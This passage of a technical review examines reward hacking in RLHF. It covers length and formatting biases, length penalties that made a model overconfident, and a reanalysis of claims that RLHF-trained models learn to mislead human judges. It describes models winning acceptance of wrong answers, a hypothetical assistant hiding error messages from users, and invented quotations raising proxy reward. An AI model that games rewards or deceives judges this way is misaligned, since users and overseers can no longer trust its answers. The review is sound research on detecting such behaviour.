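DPO also lengthens answers when it learns directly from the original preferences. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, all smaller increases than PPO produced. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) reported a larger increase in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In their dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but DPO produced answers about twice as long as either.

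DPO has no separate reward model, and in its basic form it doesn't sample new answers from the policy during training. Neither is therefore necessary for answers to grow longer, and nor are features specific to PPO, such as its clipping. The result does not rule out a learned bias toward length. A policy trained with DPO is the exact solution for an implicit reward,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

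which can be biased like any other.

Park and colleagues found that this implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the policy exploits a bias that appears only outside the training data, which would make distribution shift part of the explanation.

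However, some of that correlation may arise because the logarithm in the formula is a sum over the answer's tokens. When the tokens are sampled from the policy, each one adds a positive amount on average, because they tend to be tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy. The sum therefore tends to grow with length even if the policy has learned no preference for long answers. Training a control policy on the same pairs with shuffled labels would show how much of the correlation arises this way.

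Their other experiment provides better evidence about whether the extra length was useful. They added a term to DPO's loss that has the same effect as a fixed penalty per token. In the dialogue task, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked there, and afterward only length and KL divergence kept growing. The penalized version improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. The judge, GPT-4, is known to favor long answers, so its bias is unlikely to explain this result. Much of the length ordinary DPO added was evidently not needed for quality.

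### Adding a taste for lists

Zhang and colleagues tested a suspected cause of formatting bias by directly changing the preference data. They removed all examples containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. Then they added small numbers of pairs whose answers were the same except that the preferred one contained the format being tested. They measured the resulting bias on 200 test pairs per format. The answers in each test pair also differed only in format, so an unbiased reward model should pick the formatted one about half the time.

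The baseline picked the answer with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, the rate rose from 57.5% to 61% at the lower share and 88% at the higher one. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is up to 3.5 points, so the increase to 61% could be chance, but the other increases are too large for that.

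A very small bias in the labels is therefore enough to produce a large bias in a reward model, but this doesn't show that existing biases arose this way. The answers in each added pair differed only in format, whereas in ordinary data, answers with lists also differ in content. The added pairs also exposed the reward model to formats that Zhang and colleagues had removed from its training data. Adding the same pairs with labels assigned by coin flip would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of exposure.

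After DPO, a policy trained with a reward model that had learned to favor bold text used more of it than a policy trained with the baseline reward model. PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly samples new answers increased the use of bold text and lists more than DPO on a single batch of answers did. Even with the baseline reward model, policies used both formats more than before training. That reward model may still have been biased toward them, or the formatted answers may have been better in other ways.

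Zhang and colleagues also tried two fixes on a reward model trained on the unfiltered data, which favored bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. A two-score design like ODIN's reduced these rates to 50.5% and 53% with little loss of accuracy. Deleting every training pair that contained either format reduced the bias about as much but lowered accuracy, perhaps because it discarded 57% of the data. They did not train a policy with either corrected reward model, so although the study shows that adding a bias increases formatting, it does not show that removing an existing bias reduces it.

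### Newer reward models that penalize length

Reward models no longer all favor long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five on grade-school mathematics. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution and an incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words, and then expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one at either length.

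The oldest of the five, built on a model called DeBERTa, preferred the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short, which is no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was long. It was apparently responding to length rather than correctness. The four newer models preferred the correct solution 75% to 85% of the time when it was short, but their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Mistakes introduced during the expansion might explain some of the drop, but they would not explain why the oldest model's accuracy rose.

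Results for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, show why correlation is an unreliable test for length bias. Its rewards correlated positively with length (0.27) across a varied set of answers, yet it penalized added length in the mathematics test. Both results can be true if the longer answers in the varied set were better on average.

Fein and colleagues then intervened inside the reward models. For each model, they found the direction between its average internal activity on long correct solutions and on short correct ones, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. In the oldest model, the preference for long correct solutions over incorrect ones fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. In the newer model with the largest penalty for length, accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%.

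The effect on chosen answers was smaller. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, the correction improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five models. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that it lowered them for the fifth. Fein and colleagues did not train policies with the corrected models, so the study doesn't show whether current policies write shorter answers because of a length penalty.

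### Telling useful length from padding

Longer answers might simply mean that the policy has learned to explain more, which would not be reward hacking. In one of Singhal and colleagues' examples, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before training, the model chose paper and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminum nails. It also added a long paragraph, most of which did not improve the answer and which included a false account of why a magnet can't separate sand from salt.

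To separate the two, investigators could have an editor cut a trained policy's long answers to the length of the original answers from before training, keeping as much useful content as possible. Readers would then get the original answer, the long one or the shortened one, and try to use it, for example to solve a problem or answer questions about the subject. If the shortened answer helped as much as the long one, the extra length was padding. If it also helped more than the original, training had improved the content. As a further check, investigators could pad the original answer, which should please a judge who likes length without helping a reader.

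None of the studies above ran this experiment. It matters that readers use the answers rather than only say which they like, because raters may share the annotators' taste for length. Chen and colleagues instructed the raters in their human study to value brevity, which could have introduced the opposite bias.

### Which links rest on interventions

The link from the reward model to the policy has the best support, because experiments changed the suspected cause and retrained the policy. Balancing the Stack Exchange data and replacing the labels in Zhao and colleagues' experiment both made policies write shorter answers, and training a reward model to give bold text higher scores made a policy use more of it.

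Researchers also test reward models' own preferences by editing the answers they score. The results differ between models, and only some score an answer higher for being longer. There is less evidence that reward models overstate what people want, because testing this requires people and reward models to judge the same edited pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used only 100 pairs for length.

The evidence that annotators prefer length for its own sake consists mainly of correlations in preference data. The edited pairs are more direct evidence that people like lists. Some interventions shortened answers without lowering win rates, which supports the claim that the added length lacks value, but this held only in some settings and the judges were mostly language models. A developer whose model has started giving longer answers can therefore test the reward model's role by correcting it and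 retraining, but would still need human readers to establish that the added length was reward hacking.

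## A length penalty that made answers overconfident

When a developer removes the length bias from a reward, shorter answers alone don't show that the hack is gone or that length caused it, because the correction may have created problems of its own.

Max Lamparth and colleagues give an example in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 600 steps with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored each response, and the training reward was that score minus a penalty for length:

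$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

They used penalty weights $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. Afterward they measured length on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also asked the model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it write each answer and state the probability that the answer was right.

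| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

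Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence.

The runs differed only in the penalty, and those without it stayed at the untrained model's level on TriviaQA, so the penalty caused the fall in accuracy. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in a single run would be only about 0.03 either way, so most of the uncertainty must come from differences between seeds. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in confidence and accuracy were of borderline statistical significance.

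The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase, and higher confidence accounted for 0.04.

There was also little sign of a hack for the penalty to fix. Without the penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens and accuracy held steady, although a 256-token cap during training may have limited the growth. The experiment therefore shows a penalty causing overconfidence, which is somewhat different from a hack returning in another form after being fixed.

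Length penalties don't always do this much harm. *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes how Luc Feron and a collaborator trained two other small models on mathematics problems, using GRPO with a length penalty. The models' written reasoning became more faithful in a test that gave them hints. The pair also found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing that worried them much.

### What subtracting a feature does

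To explain their result, Lamparth and colleagues begin with how much a reward depends on a feature such as length or stated confidence. Let $\Phi$ be the vector of features measured on a response. The linear reliance of the reward on these features is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi \tilde R],$$

where the averages run over the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which developers test the reward model. These are the coefficients of an ordinary regression of reward on the features. If the coefficient for length is 2 per 100 tokens, a response 100 tokens longer than another scores about 2 points higher when the other listed features are equal.

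The simplest correction subtracts the feature's contribution:

$$M_i(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

After the subtraction, repeating the regression on the same responses gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature $i$ and leaves the others unchanged. This follows from the algebra for any reward model, so a zero coefficient shows only that the subtraction is correct.

On other responses the coefficient can be far from zero. Suppose a reward model's score rises by one point as an answer grows from 0 to 100 tokens and then stays flat, roughly the shape that Zhao and colleagues found. If all the audit responses are shorter than 100 tokens, the correction subtracts one point per 100 tokens, and the corrected reward doesn't depend on length for any of them. But if a policy writes answers of 200 to 300 tokens, the original reward already didn't depend on length, so the corrected reward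 falls by one point for every additional 100 tokens.

The GRPO experiment used a fixed penalty instead of an estimated one, so it may not fit the paper's own definition of a correction, which has to bring the reward's reliance on length closer to zero. Subtracting $\lambda$ changes the coefficient from $g$ to $g - \lambda$, so a penalty of 8 qualifies only if the reward model was giving more than 4 points per 100 tokens. The paper doesn't report $g$ for the training setup. Since the penalized answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than the untrained model's, the penalty may have replaced a small reward for length with a larger reward for brevity.

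### How confidence can change without being rewarded

Even if the reward is a perfectly linear function of the features, correcting it for length can change confidence. In the paper's mathematical example, three features of a response follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Call them length, confidence and accuracy. Length has correlation $\rho$ with confidence and $s$ with accuracy, while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The true reward is accuracy, and the proxy is

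$$a \cdot \text{length} + b \cdot \text{confidence} + \text{accuracy}.$$

Training to the exact optimum with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ moves the average of each feature. Average confidence becomes $(\rho a + b)/\tau$ under the original proxy and $b/\tau$ once the length term is gone. Average accuracy becomes $(sa + 1)/\tau$ and then $1/\tau$. The correction therefore changes the two averages by

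$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\tau}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{s a}{\tau}.$$

The correction raises confidence if longer answers tend to be less confident ($\rho$ is negative), and lowers accuracy if longer answers tend to be more accurate ($s$ is positive). Both effects appear in the GRPO experiment.

Neither change depends on $b$, the weight that the reward gives to confidence. Confidence would rise by the same amount if $b$ were zero, because the push toward long answers had been holding confidence down and the correction removes that push. The paper describes substitution as pressure redirected onto another feature, but in this example the correction adds no pressure on confidence.

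### Why a benchmark can miss the difference

The paper classifies a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on how the true reward and other spurious features change between the two. Spurious features are those that don't themselves affect the true reward. The table shows five outcomes the same correction can have in the example above, with $a$, $b$ and $\tau$ all equal to 1.

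| Outcome | $\rho$ | $s$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the developers test the reward on audit responses in which the three features are uncorrelated. The original reward, the corrected reward and the true reward are the same functions in every row, and so are the audit responses. Any score computed from them must be the same too, whether it is ranking accuracy, correlation with length or agreement with the true reward. Only the reference policy differs. This is the paper's proof that no score on the audit distribution can always separate success from substitution or overcorrection, even for someone who knows the true reward of every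 audit response. (The paper's version makes $\rho$ positive, which reverses the change in confidence but not the outcomes.)

The proof applies only when the audit responses come from a source other than the reference policy, as they usually do in reward-model benchmarks. If they come from the reference policy and $\tau$ is known, an investigator can weight each response by $e^{\tilde R/\tau}$ to estimate what training will produce. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses the reference policy rarely gives, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

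The theorem also shows that benchmark scores can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on labels of varying quality. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Such scores are useful evidence about a reward model, but they can't establish whether a particular correction worked.

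A correction can also mislead in a second way, which doesn't depend on the choice of responses. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\tau$. Subtracting a length term usually changes the spread of the scores. If the spread shrinks, the policy moves less, and a hack may fade for that reason alone. To rule this out, developers can rescale the corrected reward to match the original reward's spread before training.

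### The evidence that would be enough

The paper's positive result is that the two changes in the table are enough to classify a correction, provided developers measure them on answers from policies optimized with and without the correction. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by these changes. Its practical value is as a guide to what to measure on the policy's own answers: the true reward and every other spurious feature developers care about. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies, using best-of-n or a short training run.

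A feature missing from the list can still change unnoticed, and averages can hide changes that cancel out. The conclusion also depends on how true reward is measured. The GRPO experiment counts as harmful substitution because the paper uses TriviaQA accuracy as the measure. With MMLU accuracy, the same runs would show no harm. The paper doesn't report whether the shorter answers to the UltraFeedback prompts were better or worse.

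If the true reward falls, developers can investigate why by subtracting different fractions of the length term and retraining each time. If some fraction raises the true reward above its original level, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length probably either carried useful information or correlated, in the reference policy's outputs, with something that matters.

The backward inference would be largely justified if the developers changed how the reward treats length, held the spread of the rewards fixed, and saw the true reward clearly recover with no change in the other features they tracked.

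### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting reward biases. None of the works both measured the correction's effect on true reward in the policy's own answers and tracked a stated list of other features in those answers.

In five of the works, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Park and colleagues proposed a length penalty for DPO that, at one setting on a summarization task, lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. They called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data, which lowered true reward on RLCD. Twelve more works, including ODIN, reported higher true reward but did not track a full list of other features. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on true reward.

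The survey mostly shows that evidence is missing. A method that failed in one of several settings counts among the five, and a method that worked perfectly would still fall short if no one had measured the right features. Some of the works also fit the scheme only loosely. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' reward model ensembles don't target any single feature. The most specific gap is that none of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, although a length penalty could easily affect it.

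The evidence that two of the five methods fail comes from new tests on five reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The other method, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction. In the tests, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. The table gives the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt, and the length-adjusted win rate against the answers picked without a correction.

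| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after subtracting the curve | Win rate after subtracting the curve | Win rate after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

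Among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the curve often reversed the bias instead of removing it. As with ODIN, the pooled figure was misleading. With answers to all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The reversal can happen when prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. The pooled curve then includes differences between prompts, and subtracting it penalizes length too heavily within each prompt. The same correction lowered the Allen model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%.

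Both correlations come from answers by the same model, so a developer could have found the problem in those answers by calculating the correlation separately for each prompt. The paper presents this as a case of the gap between audit and policy-induced distributions, but the theorem concerns failures that no calculation on the audit responses would reveal. The correlation within prompts also predicts the outcome poorly, since the win rate improved slightly for the reward model with the largest reversed bias. These tests didn't track other features, so they can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

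### Redirected pressure or lost content

For the GRPO experiment, Lamparth and colleagues propose that the length penalty discouraged hedging and the policy then learned to gain reward by sounding confident. Studies they cite make this plausible by showing that models can write longer answers when unsure, and that some reward models score the same answer higher when it is stated with more confidence. Fein and colleagues also found that a bias toward overconfidence persists in leading reward models.

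A simpler explanation is that hedges and reasoning take up tokens, so a model trained with a length penalty leaves them out. Its answers would then sound more certain and be wrong more often even if the reward model did not favor confidence. The experiment doesn't exclude this. Both explanations predict that the penalty was necessary, as the runs without one show. Both also predict the steady MMLU score, because a one-letter answer contains nothing to cut. The result meets the paper's definition of substitution under either explanation, since the definition requires only that confidence changed and the true reward didn't rise. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the reward relied more on confidence in the trained policy's answers.

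The trivia test's format is weak evidence against the simpler explanation. The test asks for an answer and a probability in one step, which leaves little room for reasoning even before training. But the paper reports lengths only for UltraFeedback prompts, so we don't know how much text the penalty removed from the trivia answers.

More refusals are another possible explanation. The authors didn't measure refusals but consider an increase unlikely, partly because the grader compares each answer with a known correct one. That argument is weak, because such a grader would mark a refusal as wrong. The paper also cites a study by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a length penalty appeared to drift into over-cautious refusals. If all the measures cover the same answers, calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but at $\lambda = 8$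 the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, a difference slightly too large for rounding to explain. Some answers, such as refusals or badly formatted ones, may have counted toward accuracy without stating a usable confidence.

The most direct control is a set of answers from the untrained model that match the penalized policy's answers in length. Investigators could build this set by sampling many answers to each trivia question and keeping ones with matching lengths. Two more training runs would distinguish redirected pressure from a third possibility, that training on a strong length penalty harms the model regardless of what else the reward contains. The table shows what each explanation predicts for TriviaQA accuracy.

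| Control | Brevity alone is enough | Training on the penalty harms the model | Pressure moved onto confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model held to the same length | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Same penalty, with reward model scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Same penalty, with the reward model's taste for confidence removed | Falls | Falls | Holds |

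The first control takes little compute because it needs no training. If the untrained model's accuracy fell to about 0.41 at the matched length, length alone would explain the drop, without any redirected pressure. If it stayed near 0.56, training must have changed more than length, and the third control would be needed to test whether the reward model's tendency to reward confidence was responsible.

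## Models said to have learned to mislead human judges

If people can't easily check a model's answers, training on their judgments may make the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this result on two tasks. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted more of their answers, including more wrong ones.

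Wen and colleagues attributed their result to "standard, innocuous practices" and called it U-Sophistry, with the U for "unintended". In earlier studies, researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive or by using a reward built to be hacked. In Wen and colleagues' account, a reward model trained on human judgments inherits the judges' weaknesses, and the policy learns to exploit them.

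### What the judges accepted

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions from QuALITY, whose passages average 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. They used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.

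For the programming task, a model wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues studied how their judges checked code. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy reward rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This proxy correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between judges.

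Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers to the reading questions, with three minutes and the full passage for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option of running it. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
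|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than a coin flip after training.

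The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual judges in the three settings (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049), so a few gullible judges don't explain the increase either. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the original model's. They used the full three minutes on both models' answers to the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

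Wen and colleagues also retrained the models with the true reward in place of the proxy. Accuracy rose on both tasks, and the models misled judges far less often, so PPO alone was not enough to produce the effect. But this control replaces the whole proxy, so it can't show whether the problem was human judgment or the way the researchers had built the reward.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reanalyzed the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of a 2026 machine-learning conference, and found a possible fault of the second kind. They had planned to build on the study, but noticed that their retrained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

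The code offered a possible explanation. During training, the policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the passage.

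If 88% of the questions were pure guesswork and the policy answered all the others correctly, it would be right 56% of the time. The real limit may be higher, because GPT-4o had to say whether the shortened text settled the answer "unambiguously". A passage that only made one answer more likely would have failed that test. A better measure would be how often a strong model answers correctly from the shortened text.

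The preference for one letter could itself also be a cause. A policy that almost never answers A has few chances to learn when A is correct, even from a perfect reward. This would be a failure of exploration, which falls under optimizer dynamics.

### Why missing information is misspecification

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what a reward model learns when labelers can't observe everything that matters. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A log without errors might mean that the installation failed and the assistant hid the message. If the user interprets such logs optimistically, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

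Let $G(s)$ be the true value of what happened, $s$, and let $O(s)$ be the part of it that the labeler observes. The labeler's belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ gives a probability to each thing $s'$ that might have happened. If labelers compare outcomes by their expected value under this belief, unlimited comparisons lead the reward model to

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

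up to a constant. Two outcomes that look the same to the labeler get the same reward, even if one is much worse. More labels of the same kind only make the estimate of $G_{\text{obs}}$ more precise, so missing information is a form of misspecification and not estimation noise.

Suppose that in the reading task a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, and that a labeler without the passage gives a bare answer a 50% chance of being right and an answer with a quotation a 70% chance (these percentages are invented). A policy that guesses and is right half the time can then raise its proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.7 by adding an invented quotation to every answer, though it is still right only half the time. Lang and colleagues measure how much an observer overrates an outcome as $\max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, where $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the observer's estimate of the outcome's value and $G$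 is its true value. In this example, the average overrating rises from 0.25 to 0.35. They call such an increase deceptive inflation when the policy is compared with the one that is best by the true reward.

This reward favors neither right answers nor wrong ones. If missing information of this kind is the cause, accuracy should stay flat while the proxy reward rises. Accuracy should fall only if the most convincing arguments tend to support wrong answers.

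The direct test would be to collect equal numbers of new labels from people with and without the passage. If missing information caused the hack, only the labels from people with the passage should help, provided the reward model also receives the passage. In a similar test, restoring information about the food to the reward model helped Tien and colleagues' feeding robot.

### What the ablation shows

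Chandna and colleagues tested their explanation by giving both the policy and the general reward model the full passage. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, rewrote the reward model's prompt, and retuned the learning rate and KL penalty. The proxy reward rose again, and accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. In the original study, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

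Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer within the token limit. Accuracy starts at 36% on the training curve, which is below chance, and some early responses reached the limit before giving an answer. But guessing on every question would score only about 50%, so the final accuracy must reflect information about the passages.

They then ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance. If the missing text had been the whole cause, the hack should have returned. They report that it did not return under the definition of reward hacking they use here, which is a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy.

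Their runs therefore don't support their statement that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text. By their definition, the hack disappeared before they restored the text, so either one of the other changes was enough to remove it or the original fall in accuracy was due to chance. That fall was about two points, and a single accuracy estimate from 250 questions has a standard error of about three points.

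The looser working definition of reward hacking also counts cases where accuracy stays flat, and it leads to a different conclusion. By that definition, the hack occurred in the ablation but not in the run with full passages. The two runs differed in the text, so the missing text was a cause of the hack in the new setup. This is the strongest evidence in the reanalysis. The looser definition suits the question better because the missing-information explanation predicts flat accuracy.

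It still doesn't establish the cause in the original setup. The ablation also may not have reproduced the original lack of information, because the new prompts describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified against the passage. If that system was running in the ablation, the reward model could penalize invented quotations without seeing the passage, which the original reward model could not do.

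### The runs that would settle it

The reanalysis covers three combinations of text, model and prompting. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, has eight:

| Passage | Model | Prompting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut or missing | Llama 2 | Answer first | Proxy rises, accuracy falls slightly |
| Cut or missing | Llama 2 | Reasoning first | Not run |
| Cut or missing | Llama 3.1 | Answer first | Not run |
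| Cut or missing | Llama 3.1 | Reasoning first | Proxy rises, accuracy near chance |
| Complete | Llama 2 | Answer first | Not run |
| Complete | Llama 2 | Reasoning first | Not run |
| Complete | Llama 3.1 | Answer first | Not run |
| Complete | Llama 3.1 | Reasoning first | Proxy rises, accuracy reaches 72% |

The most informative untried run would use complete passages, Llama 2 and the original prompts. If accuracy rose along with the proxy reward, missing text would have been necessary for the original hack. If accuracy stayed flat, the old model or prompts could sustain the hack without any missing text. The two untried runs with cut passages would help show whether the new model or the new prompting stopped the slight fall in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues also changed the optimizer settings, so these should be the same in every run, or at least fixed for each model.

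Many of the passages are too long for Llama 2's context window, but the policy doesn't need the whole passage. Investigators could replace the opening 482 tokens with a 482-token excerpt that contains the evidence for the answer. This would restore the missing information without changing the input's length. It would also need much less compute than the critics' long-context runs, each of which occupied eight large graphics processors for about three days.

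"Complete" also combines two changes, because it gives the passage to both the policy and the reward model. Separating them doubles the design to 16 combinations. If only the policy has the passage, it could learn to answer correctly, but the reward model would provide little incentive to do so. If only the reward model has the passage, it could penalize false claims, but the policy would still have to guess at many answers. Giving the passage to both should therefore improve accuracy by much more than the sum of the two separate effects.

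Human judges would also have to evaluate the answers from each run, since the original claim was about misleading people. At three minutes each, 250 answers take 12.5 hours, so judging one trained model from each of the eight combinations would take 100 hours. Wen and colleagues' whole human study took 150 hours. Running several seeds for each combination would multiply the judging time.

### The authors' reply

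The original authors responded in a version of the reanalysis posted on LessWrong, an online forum, in December 2025. They wrote that popular reinforcement learning frameworks often truncate inputs, and that many companies can't afford the long contexts that leading laboratories can. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They described the flaws in the reward as part of the design, but said they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people.

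This was an extreme case of truncation, even if truncation is common. Llama 2 could have taken in about 8.5 times as much text, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would have good reason not to train on questions the policy mostly couldn't answer.

The argument about hurried judges is more plausible, but it doesn't quite fit the experiment. Wen and colleagues' own judges had the passage, and in three minutes a judge reading 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of an average one or look for the part cited in the argument being judged. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in one of these had other aids, including a tool that verified quotations. A more realistic reward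 model would receive the passage and learn from the verdicts of people who had three minutes to consult it.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Chandna and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the missing passage. An appendix table in the paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could not have learned from the table what each model was given.

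### What survives for reading and programming

The reanalysis does not dispute that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models on the reading task. The claim that ordinary training and human weakness were responsible is now much weaker, because the reward model lacked information that the judges had. The missing text probably contributed, but nobody has tested this by restoring it in the original setup.

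The corrected run doesn't show that the effect on people would disappear either. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively than before in the cases it gets wrong. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, reran only one of the three settings and had the budget for only a few runs. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, even though it didn't have the passage during its own training or when it scored the policy's answers. They accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems optimized for user feedback. A later case examines flattery in ChatGPT.

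Truncation casts less doubt on the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens. They suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But they did not retrain the programming model, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

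The run with the true reward is evidence that truncation was not the whole cause. If that run used the same limits, as seems likely, accuracy rose and judges became better calibrated despite truncation, so the weak proxy was necessary for the effect. The proxy is misspecified because a program that passes two easy tests may still fail the others. The statistical evidence is weaker than for reading, with only ten judges and a p-value just under 0.05.

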